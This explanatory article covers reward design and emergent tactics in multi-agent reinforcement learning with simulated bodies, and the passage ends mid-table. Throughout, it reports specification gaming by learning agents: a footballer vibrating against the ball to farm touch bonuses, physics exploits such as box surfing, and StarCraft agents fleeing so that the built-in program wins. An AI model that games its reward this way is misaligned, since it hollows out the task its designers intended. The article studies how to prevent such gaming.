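# Specification gaming and emergent tactics in embodied multi-agent reinforcement learning

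## How reward, self-play and simulated bodies produce tactics and loopholes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, or agents, learn at the same time in a shared world. Embodied agents also have bodies, either robots or jointed figures in a simulation, and have to walk, turn, push and keep their balance to get anything done. Researchers have trained these agents to race and to play football, hide-and-seek, sumo and tag.

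The agents develop tactics that no programmer wrote. They also collect reward in ways their designers didn't intend, by exploiting a badly chosen bonus, a missing rule or a fault in the simulated physics. The same learning process produces both, and they are often hard to tell apart. A game small enough to describe completely shows how the process works.

### Football on twenty squares

In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) put two players and a ball on a four-by-five grid. Each turn, both players choose to step north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the computer carries out the two moves in random order. A player that carries the ball into the goal scores a point. If a player tries to enter the other's square, it stays where it is and the other player ends up with the ball.

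A *policy* is the learned rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, here the two positions and who has the ball. The *reward* is one point for a goal, and because one player's gain is the other's loss, the game is *zero-sum*. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Each player tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

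where r₃, for example, is the reward three moves ahead. Littman set γ to 0.9, so a goal five moves away is worth about 0.59 of a point now, and a goal twenty moves away about 0.12. One can also read γ as the chance that play continues after each move. On either reading it pays to score soon.

A *Markov game* is the general form of this. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. The rewards need not be opposed. Under a *team reward*, for instance, every member receives the same amount, whoever earned it.

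Littman's reward has no term for defending, but the rule about occupied squares makes it worthwhile to stand where the opponent is about to step. A player that learns to do this has acquired an *emergent tactic*, a repeated pattern of play that no reward term or script directly specifies. A good defender can block any predictable attack indefinitely, so the attacker has to choose at random, for example between standing still and stepping south.

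A player's win rate depends heavily on its opponent, and a high one can hide a weakness that no opponent has yet exploited. Littman trained one player against random moves, which then won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written one. A second player used the same learning algorithm but practised against another learner, and it beat the hand-written player 76.3% of the time. Littman attributed this to luck, because its defence happened to suit that opponent. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, and neither player won a game. Two other players, trained with an algorithm that prepares for the worst possible opponent, still won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers.

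### Why an improving opponent replaces the lesson plan

Each player is part of the other's environment, so whenever one learns, the other faces a different problem, even though the scoring rule stays the same. If an attacker always runs straight at the goal, the defender has a reason to stand in the way. Once the defender does, running straight no longer works and the attacker has a reason to hesitate or sidestep, after which the defender's habit stops working.

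Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use the term *autocurriculum* for a series of challenges that agents create for one another by interacting. They illustrate the idea with a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player lays black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player laying white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia. Autocurricula are attractive in practice because somebody otherwise has to invent each new task by hand, which Leibo and colleagues regard as a bottleneck for the whole field.

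Most such training takes the form of *self-play*, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play gives the agent an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage. The opponent can also exploit the agent's errors, which creates pressure to correct them. In a zero-sum game, this is enough to replace a hand-written curriculum, because the opponents provide the challenges and the designer only has to define what counts as winning.

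Self-play does not guarantee progress. Strategies can be *non-transitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Players may then cycle through the same few strategies indefinitely. They can also forget how to beat an old opponent once they stop meeting it. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common training routine, in which one side freezes its policy while the other adapts, and then they swap. This tends to produce policies that specialize against a single opponent, so developers keep a pool of past policies and draw practice opponents from it, favoring the difficult ones.

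A player moving at random on a field of twenty squares sometimes reaches the goal, but a simulated humanoid moving at random falls over and may never touch the ball, let alone score. Designers therefore add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate steps such as approaching the ball. Some set the size of these rewards through *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, including their reward weights. Shaping makes the task learnable, but the agent is then no longer rewarded only for goals. One early football agent learned to vibrate against the ball because it was rewarded for every touch.

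### What a physics engine computes

A simulated body needs a *physics engine*, a program that calculates how the body moves. A common choice is MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), an open-source engine that Google DeepMind acquired in 2021. MuJoCo's *Overview* describes a model as consisting of bodies with mass, joints that let them move relative to one another, shapes that can collide, and actuators that turn a control signal into a force. The policy supplies the control signals. The engine then advances the simulation by one *time step*, typically a few thousandths of a second, and the cycle repeats.

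Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, divide the engine's work into three routines. One handles the motion of jointed bodies as if nothing touched them. Another finds which shapes touch or overlap. The last computes the contact forces. Put together, they solve

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

for the accelerations a. Here M holds the masses and their distribution, c covers gravity and the effects of rotation, τ is the force from the motors, f is the contact force, and Jᵀ converts a push at the point of contact into its effect on the joints. From the accelerations the engine gets new velocities, and from those new positions.

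The difficult term is f. Real surfaces resist each other because their atoms repel at short range, and friction arises because microscopic bumps catch and deform. Nobody can simulate that at the scale of a robot, so physics engines imitate the two visible effects: solid objects do not pass through each other, and sliding uses up energy. Even this simplified law leads to equations that are very hard to solve exactly when friction is included. MuJoCo's developers replaced them with an easier optimisation problem that can be solved quickly and reliably. As a result, contacts are soft. Bodies can sink slightly into one another, and an object that should stay put creeps slowly under a sideways push, even with plenty of friction. Beker and colleagues add that sliding objects may lift off the surface.

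Whether softness counts as an error is debatable. MuJoCo's developers argue in the manual's *Computation* chapter that real materials deform too, and that hard and soft models are both approximations. That seems fair for a rubber foot on a floor, but less convincing for a test in *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026), in which a small sphere struck a block at an angle. In MuJoCo, the block repeatedly penetrated the ground and gained kinetic energy with no physical source. The test comes from the developers of a competing simulator, and other settings might have helped. But in *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues reimplemented the main methods and also found that some common approximations severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

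The time step also causes errors. A ball travelling at 10 metres a second moves 5 centimetres in a 5-millisecond step, so it can be in front of a wall at one step and partly inside it at the next. MuJoCo's developers warn that bodies which start out overlapping can fly apart under large repulsive forces. Shorter steps reduce these errors but slow the simulation. MuJoCo's *Overview* says that a model tuned for speed uses the longest step at which it remains stable, which usually means that extreme conditions can still make it unstable. An engineer testing one design may never meet those conditions, but a learning agent may well find them, because it tries millions of movements and repeats those that were rewarded.

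A *physics exploit* is a way to win that depends on such a fault or on an ability that no real body would have. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, could surf on boxes because they could push themselves along without touching the ground.

### Specification gaming and three gaps

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. This is the usual definition, from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), and many researchers call the same behaviour reward hacking. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification along with the reward, so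 a missing wall or a simulator bug can misstate a task just as a badly written reward function can.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 firsthand accounts of surprising behaviour, sorts the cases into two kinds. In a *reward loophole*, the reward is flawed, and the agent follows the rules but pursues the wrong goal. Designers can fix this by changing what they reward. In the other kind, the reward is reasonable but the environment is under-constrained, so the agent gets round the challenge by exploiting a glitch or an omission. This requires fixing the bug or adding the missing rule.

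Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between environment and reward problems "necessarily fuzzy", and a case from the combat game StarCraft II shows why. Agents learning to fight without a shaping reward learned to run out of the area under their control, because the game's competent built-in program then took over and won the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues file the case under environments because the designers fixed it by changing the area's boundary. They write that the same behaviour would have gone under rewards if the designers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

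For embodied games it helps to ask about three separate gaps.

- The *reward gap* lies between the training reward and winning. It opens when a designer pays for touches, speed or closeness to the ball as well as for victory.
- The *rules gap* lies between winning and the game the designer had in mind. A simulation enforces only what somebody has programmed, and people bring to a playground a good many rules that nobody states.
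- The *physics gap* lies between simulated and real physics.

Flawed rewards belong to the reward gap. Under-constrained environments can involve the rules gap, which a referee can close, or the physics gap, which only a better simulator or a real robot can close.

Suppose two simulated humanoids learn to play football with one point per goal as their only reward, and the defender learns to throw itself at the attacker's legs. There is no reward gap, because the move prevents goals and so counts as good defending by that measure. In football as people play it, the move is a foul that the designer forgot to forbid. If it works only because the physics engine launches the attacker across the pitch when the two bodies overlap, it is also a physics exploit and useless for building a robot footballer. A researcher who only wants to test the learning algorithm might still be pleased with the result.

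Krakovna and colleagues make much the same point about motive, and they place unexpected solutions on a spectrum with no objective way to divide the good from the bad. At the good end they put Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Nobody calls that move an exploit because in Go the reward can simply be the win, the written rules are the whole game, and there is no physics to get wrong. With all three gaps closed, any way of winning is acceptable, which is rarely true of games between simulated bodies.

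Roboticists study the gap between simulated and real physics because they want *sim-to-real transfer*, which means running on a physical robot a policy that learned in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) warns that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors. It distinguishes the difference between the simulated and real worlds from the difference in how one policy performs in them. A policy can perform similarly in both worlds even when they differ greatly, provided it does not rely on the parts the simulator gets wrong. Engineers try to achieve this through *domain randomisation*, varying masses, friction, layouts and other conditions during training so that a policy cannot depend on one setting.

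### What other learners add

A single agent can do all of the above. Other learners change which loopholes come to light and what they are worth.

Opponents can drive an agent to discover a loophole. A trick that gains nothing against a weak opponent may become the best move once the opponent has learned to block the usual strategies. For example, the seekers began box surfing after the hiders had started locking the ramps.

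Other learning agents can also punish an agent for exploiting a loophole. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents that were rewarded for damage and let enemy units regrow their shields so that they could shoot the shields down again. The enemy was a fixed program, and an opponent that learned might have used that time to win. The threat of losing deters an agent only if a loss reduces its reward by more than the loophole adds, so a large enough bonus can still make losing worthwhile.

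Players can also exploit a loophole together. If two players are both rewarded for each touch of the ball, they could knock it back and forth and ignore the goals, each depending on the other to keep collecting reward. This cannot happen while their rewards are strictly opposed, but shaping rewards and team rewards both remove that strict opposition.

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats such failures as a distinct class, in which an agent that can do well in some settings harms its own results because of what others do. One of his five types is adversarial optimisation, where an opponent steers towards the situations that its victim handles worst, as Littman's challengers did to the frozen players. Manheim also suspects that self-play is prone to reinforcing errors in an agent's model of its world. This worry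 is reasonable for simulated bodies. If two copies of a policy rely on the same fault in the physics, each still wins about half the time against the other, so the fault doesn't show up in the score.

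## Rewarding contact with the ball, and when a bonus can be farmed

An agent farms a bonus when it collects the bonus over and over without getting nearer to what the bonus was supposed to encourage. In one of the oldest examples, a football-playing agent was rewarded for touching the ball as well as for scoring goals, and it learned to reach the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as it could. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public catalogue that Victoria Krakovna maintains, credits the story to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, "Policy invariance under reward transformations". Parr (2024) retells it in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, and adds that the player never tried to score. Neither account gives the size of the bonus, but made-up numbers are enough to show why vibrating earns so much reward.

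### What a touch is worth

Suppose that a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, that each touch earns 0.1, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. A player that touches the ball every second step, starting now, collects

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.99⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

A player that ignores the bonus and scores at step 50 earns a discounted return of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Seven touches, which take about a dozen steps, are worth more. Repeated touches still earn more if play restarts after each goal, because scoring every 50 steps forever is worth only about 1.5.

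An opponent may not stop this either. If conceding a goal carries a penalty of 1, and the opponent takes the ball and scores at step 50, the vibrating player has already collected about 1.99 from touches. The discounted penalty is 0.61, which leaves the player with 1.38, more than twice what the goalscorer earned.

A smaller bonus can prevent endless vibrating, but how small it must be depends on how far the agent is from scoring. With these numbers, vibrating stops being worthwhile once a touch earns less than about 0.012 if a goal is 50 steps away, or about 0.003 if it is 200 steps away. A beginner may be much further from scoring than that, so a bonus small enough to be safe early in training may be too small to teach anything. Parr says the right balance is hard to find.

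The catalogue also lists a simulated bicycle from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for staying upright and for progress towards a goal point, but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal point. Like the footballer, it had found a loop, a series of moves that ends where it began and leaves the agent with more reward each time.

### Potential-based shaping

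Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy makes every such loop worthless. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is high for promising states and low for poor ones. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for entering a promising state and penalizes it for leaving. The name comes from potential energy in physics. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, and so no gravitational potential energy, whatever the route.

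Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted to the start, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), which the second subtracts. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last remaining term shrinks to zero and the sum is −Φ(s₀). The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent's behaviour can't change the total.

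For the footballer, let Φ be 0.1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. With a discount factor of 0.99, making contact earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Breaking contact one step later earns 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099, so the two rewards cancel. Staying in contact gains nothing either. Each further step in contact earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001, and over an endless episode these discounted penalties add up to 0.099, which cancels the reward for making contact.

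The theorem applies to a *Markov decision process*, which is a Markov game with a single agent. Adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided that Φ depends only on the state and that the γ in F is the agent's discount factor. Parr gives a short proof. If Q(s, a) is the best total an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, shaping lowers it by Φ(s) for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. For any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which it changes the optimal policy. It may be harmless in the task at hand, but the designer has to establish that separately.

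Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. In one case from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a player in the simulator Google Research Football was supposed to beat a goalkeeper one-on-one. Instead, it kicked the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper had to leave his goal to throw it in, which gave the player a clear shot. If that is the best way to score, it remains the best way whatever potential is used for shaping. Potential-based shaping keeps a bonus from widening the reward gap, but it doesn't address the rules gap or the physics gap.

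A bonus with a fixed total can still help because the agent has not learned that total when training begins. It receives 0.099 when it first reaches the ball, perhaps thousands of steps before its first goal, so it learns early that being at the ball is valuable. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's initial estimates of how good each state is. A good choice of Φ speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but the choice doesn't change which policy is optimal.

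It is less clear how much potential-based shaping speeds up learning on a complicated body. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared shaping methods on a running humanoid robot and found that potentials made learning only marginally faster than ordinary bonuses did. Their main advantage was that they were much easier to tune. The paper also notes that most successes in robot learning have used ordinary bonuses, which lack the guarantee that potentials provide.

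### With several learners

When other agents are learning too, there may be no single optimal policy to preserve, since the best way to play depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the telescoping sum shifts the remaining agent's total by −Φ(s₀) whatever it does, so any deviation that gained nothing before still gains nothing. The argument applies to each agent separately, so it holds however many agents receive shaping and whether or not they share a potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same for general-sum games, in which the players'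 rewards need not be opposed.

Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive for opponents to knock the ball back and forth for touch bonuses, because neither player can change the total extra reward it receives.

Agents can still end up at a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small coordination game. The first player chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each player picks one of two actions, and the pair earns 10 if the actions match and loses 10 if they don't. The equilibria are the safe branch and the two ways of matching. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

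Without shaping, the agents settled on matching in 72% of cases. A potential that was highest in the matching state raised this to 100%. A potential that was highest in the mismatching state lowered it to 0%, and those agents all chose the safe branch. They did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium and potentials cannot make it one. A plain bonus can make mismatching an equilibrium. With a bonus of 30 for entering the mismatching state and no penalty for leaving it, the agents learned to mismatch, even though they lost 10 every time.

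This guarantee is therefore weaker for teams than it sounds. A bad potential made these agents lose only one point out of ten, but they could lose more in a game with worse equilibria. The choice of equilibrium matters less between two players with strictly opposed rewards, since all equilibria of such a game give the same expected score. A potential can help or harm teammates more than it can such opponents. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (2011), for example, tested potentials that encouraged players in a ball-possession game to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles.

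### The final whistle and shifting potentials

The cancellation above relied on an endless episode. If play stops after T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

and the agent can influence the first term by choosing where to finish. Suppose that Φ is 2 when the ball is right beside the opponents' goal, and that the episode ends when the ball goes out of play. A player that rolls the ball out next to the post at step 50 keeps 0.61 × 2, or about 1.21. If the designer has given the state after a goal a potential of 0, scoring at the same moment brings only 0.61 and the player does better to miss.

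The fix is to set the potential to 0 in every state that ends the episode. The last step then subtracts the agent's remaining potential, so the bonuses again total −Φ(s₀). The reward for the step on which the player scores is now 1 − 2 = −1, but the player is no worse off overall because it received the 2 earlier. If a time limit exists only for convenience in training, the learning algorithm can estimate the value of playing on, including the potential, and the designer can leave the final potential unchanged.

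Changing the potentials during training can let the player farm the bonus if the designer recalculates them carelessly. Suppose touching the ball has a potential of 0.1, and the player earns 0.099 for making contact. If the designer then halves that potential and the player loses only 0.05 for leaving the ball, it gains about 0.05 overall. If the potentials keep rising and falling, it can do this repeatedly. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantees still hold if the penalty for leaving a state uses the potential that the state had when the agent arrived. The sum then telescopes as before, even if the potentials never converge. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, however, because an initial estimate cannot account for later changes.

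### Velocity and possession

Many football projects use bonuses that fall outside the theorem, some only narrowly. Parr notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus. This equals the proper shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small extra reward for being in a high-potential state. For the touch bonus, the extra reward is 0.001 a step, or at most a discounted total of 0.1 over an endless episode. That could change a close decision but could not outweigh a goal worth 0.61.

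A bonus for velocity towards the ball can be nearly as safe if moving away counts as negative. Velocity is change in distance over time, so an advance and the retreat that follows it then cancel, apart from the same small reward. If moving away counts as zero instead, a player can move back and forth and collect the bonus on every approach. The bicycle's reward had this flaw.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) used two velocity bonuses, one for the player's movement towards the ball and one for the ball's movement towards the opponents' goal. In matches, only the teammate closest to the ball received the first bonus. This removes the incentive for the whole team to chase the ball, though it would not stop the closest player from moving back and forth to collect the bonus repeatedly if moving away carried no penalty. The second bonus is harder to farm,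 because somebody has to bring the ball back before anyone can send it forward again, and in a match the opponents are in the way.

Possession bonuses can be checked for loops in the same way. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) trained several football policies with different mixtures of rewards. Gaining possession earned 0.2 and losing it brought a penalty of 0.2, so giving the ball away and winning it back gained a player almost nothing. But some policies could also earn 0.1 for a successful slide tackle, with no matching penalty. In principle, a player could give the ball away, win it back with a slide tackle and gain 0.1, and ten such rounds would earn as much as a goal. Whether this is practical depends on the opponents, who might score while they have the ball.

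The designers in the same project gave one policy a reward of 0.0003 for holding the ball, to make its play more cautious. If the policy receives this reward at every step, the total is 0.9 over 3,000 steps, before discounting.

### Caps, fading and checkpoints

A simpler defence is to limit how much a bonus can add to the score. Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, evolved a team for the 1998 RoboCup, the annual robot-football competition, instead of training it by reinforcement learning. They scored each team on a list of achievements, scaled so that each item outweighed all the lesser ones together. Getting near the ball could change the score by at most a thousandth and kicking it by at most a hundredth, while each goal counted for a full point, so the small items hardly mattered once a team could score goals. The kicking score also improved only when the ball rolled out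 of kicking range, so jittering against the ball would not have raised it. The drawback of this scaling is that the learning method has to detect very small differences in score. That is easy when evolution ranks whole teams by their totals, but harder for an agent that learns step by step from noisy rewards.

Designers can also fade a bonus out over training, as in the training of some simulated sumo wrestlers, or let population-based training adjust its weight according to match results. Fading ensures that the agent finishes training on the real objective, but the bonus can still be farmed until then. If the touch bonus falls linearly from 0.1 to 0, it stays above the 0.012 threshold for the first 88% of the schedule. A player that has spent all that time vibrating may never have scored, so it has no experience of goals to learn from when the bonus is gone.

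Giving a bonus only once is the more direct way to stop agents from repeating an action to collect it. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) gave each player a large bonus the first time the ball came within kicking distance, and from then on rewarded kicks and dribbles that brought the ball closer to the opponents' goal. Google Research Football, which Kurach and colleagues released in 2019, has a *checkpoint reward* that divides the way to the opponents' goal into ten zones. A team receives 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each zone, up to a total of 1 per episode. When it scores, it also receives any remaining zone bonuses, so it has no reason to visit the other zones before shooting.

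A team cannot farm a checkpoint by crossing it repeatedly. If the bonuses were renewed with each new spell of possession, a team could collect them again by losing the ball and winning it back. Even without renewal, a team that reaches the last zone and loses the ball keeps the full bonus, which is worth as much as a goal. Potential-based shaping would subtract that bonus at the end of the episode. Because the checkpoint reward is never subtracted, it can favour a reckless run upfield over patient play that is more likely to produce a goal.

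*R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a finer version of this idea in RoboCup's two-dimensional simulator. It divided the pitch into a 32-by-50 grid and estimated, for each cell, how likely an attack with the ball there is to end in a goal, from 0.0041 to 0.5714. When the team moves the ball to a cell with a higher value than its best so far in the episode, it receives a bonus of twice the increase. The bonus counts only when one of the team's players is close enough to kick the ball, so the team gains nothing from an opponent's mistake until it reaches the ball. When the team scores, it receives whatever remains of the bonus. The bonus totals at most about 1.13, on top of 1 for the goal.

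They compared this bonus with an *action mask*, a set of hand-written rules that removes impossible actions and forces a player to shoot whenever it has a chance to shoot. The attackers learned with MAPPO, a common algorithm for training teams, against defenders that followed a fixed program. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a goal, averaged over three training runs. The one-on-one attackers trained for 3 million steps and the others for 5 million.

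| Scenario | Bonus and mask | Mask only | Bonus only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker against one defender | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Attack with a supporting teammate | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Attack that needs a passing lane | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Attack on a compact defence | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A lone attacker scored often enough by chance to learn from goals alone, and the bonus made little difference. In the three team scenarios, agents with neither the bonus nor the mask never scored. Either one was enough in two of those scenarios, but agents needed both against the compact defence. Three runs are too few to read much into the smaller gaps, and the results depend on the algorithm. QMIX, another method for training teams, failed in all three team scenarios when it had the bonus but no mask.

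In full eleven-a-side matches, even with both aids and 30 million steps of training, the MAPPO team lost by an average of 10.6 goals. It improved the value of its best ball position by only about 0.03 per match, so it was barely collecting the bonus and was not farming it. Qin and colleagues used fixed opponents throughout and leave self-play to future work, so it remains unclear how well the bonus would work against opponents that learn.

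## Sumo, blocking and goal-kicking between simulated bodies

Contests between simulated bodies date back to 1994, the same year as Littman's football on a grid. That year, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims placed pairs of creatures made of jointed blocks on either side of a cube and let them compete for it for eight seconds. He bred the creatures by simulated evolution, in which the top fifth of each generation survived and altered copies of the survivors replaced the rest. The alterations changed both the creatures' bodies and the circuits that moved them.

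If d₁ and d₂ are the two creatures' final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

Two creatures that both finish 1 unit from the cube score 1 each. If one shoves the other back to 3 units, its own score rises to 1.5, although it is no closer to the cube. The scoring therefore rewarded obstruction, and many creatures evolved to obstruct their rivals. Some pushed the rival aside, and others covered the cube with their bodies. The overall winner swept the cube away with one arm and caught it with the other.

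A tall creature could win by simply toppling onto the cube, so Sims started every creature behind a slanting plane that forced taller bodies further back. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he also points to a reel of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. Most of his creatures moved the same way whatever their rival did, so they adapted between generations and rarely during a contest.

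### Four games and their rewards

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, kept the bodies fixed and trained policies that could react to an opponent. They worked in MuJoCo with two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. A policy observes its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the opponent's position and joint angles. The agents played four games, with these rewards at the end:

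| Game | Aim | Reward for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the line behind the opponent first | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser, −1,000 each if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner tries to reach the line and the blocker tries to stop it | Runner: 1,000 or −1,000. Blocker: 1,000 for stopping the runner and standing at the end, 0 for stopping it but having fallen, −1,000 for letting it through |
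| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of a round ring | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser, −1,000 each for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker tries to score and the goalkeeper tries to prevent it | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser. A successful goalkeeper gets 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for still standing |

A goalkeeper that strays more than 3 units from its goal loses at once. Bansal and colleagues added the two goalkeeping bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic. Giving a fallen blocker zero reward also encourages realistic play, since it makes lying in the runner's way a poor tactic even when it succeeds. In Sumo, each wrestler receives the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat, which discourages stalling but means the game is not strictly zero-sum.

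Training begins with a shaping reward, which Bansal and colleagues call the exploration reward and gradually fade out. At each step the agent receives

r = αs + (1 − α)R

where s is the exploration reward and R is the reward for the result, which is zero until the last step of the game. The weight α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. That is typically 10 to 15% of the whole run. For a sumo humanoid, s is 5 points a step for keeping its body above a set height and −5 for being below it, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small charges for effort and impacts. A kicker's exploration reward grows as it gets closer to the ball and as the ball gets closer to the goal.

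To test the effect of the fading, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the full exploration reward to the end, as well as the reward for the result. These agents lost clearly to the ones whose exploration reward had faded. The sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The goalkeepers stood up but didn't defend. The kickers carried the ball along with them instead of kicking it, and a goalkeeper from the other group easily stopped them.

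With a permanent bonus, a wrestler can expect more reward from standing than from attacking unless the attack is very likely to succeed. The discount factor was 0.995. In a bout limited to 500 steps, ignoring the smaller terms, standing until the end earns about 918 in bonuses and incurs a discounted draw penalty of 82, for a total of about 837. An attack that settles the bout at step 100 brings a total of 1,000 if it succeeds and −212 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 87%. Without the bonus, a chance of about 43% is enough.

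### Choosing practice opponents

When Bansal and colleagues trained each agent against the newest version of its opponent, one agent pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Training against randomly chosen old versions was more stable. To find out how far back to go, they trained sumo wrestlers under four rules and had them fight one another. Under each rule, they picked the opponent at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the newest version, so δ = 1 means only the newest version and δ = 0 means the whole history. The table gives the average share of bouts won and lost against wrestlers trained under the other three rules, with the remaining bouts being draws.

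| Practice opponents | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Ants did best when they trained against opponents drawn from the whole history of versions, and humanoids did best with opponents from the newer half. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small arena, whereas a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. Humanoids that trained against the whole history lost as often as those that trained against only the newest version.

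Even when training included past versions, agents that trained for a very long time specialized in beating their own partner and did badly against opponents from a separate training run. To address this, Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together, each against the others and their past versions. The best humanoid from such a pool beat the best of three humanoids trained separately, but the pool made little difference for ants. Agents also overfit to fixed layouts. A kicker trained with the ball always in the same place learned to kick only from there, but one trained with fully random positions from the start never learned to kick. The researchers therefore started with little variation and added more during training.

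### Feints, ducking and wind

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. In one training run of Sumo, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring, where a charging wrestler could carry on over the line. Other humanoids adopted a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents down with their heads. Ants used their legs to topple each other. Kickers darted left and right once close to the ball, apparently to wrong-foot the goalkeeper, which had learned to move in response to them.

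The reward has no term for ducking, sidestepping or feinting, so these tactics are emergent. Each makes sense as a response to something the opponent had already learned, as expected in an autocurriculum. However, the evidence is mostly video, and Bansal and colleagues picked highlights. They don't count how often each move occurred, and they note that runs with different random starting points often produced different behaviour.

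They did measure whether the skills were of any use outside the game. They took a humanoid trained in Sumo, removed the opponent, filled the opponent's part of its observations with zeros and subjected it to gusts of wind. A gust struck every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its force at each step. For comparison, they did the same to a humanoid that had learned to walk by itself. These are the average numbers of steps before a fall, over 200 trials of at most 500 steps:

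| Force of the gust | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo humanoid | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
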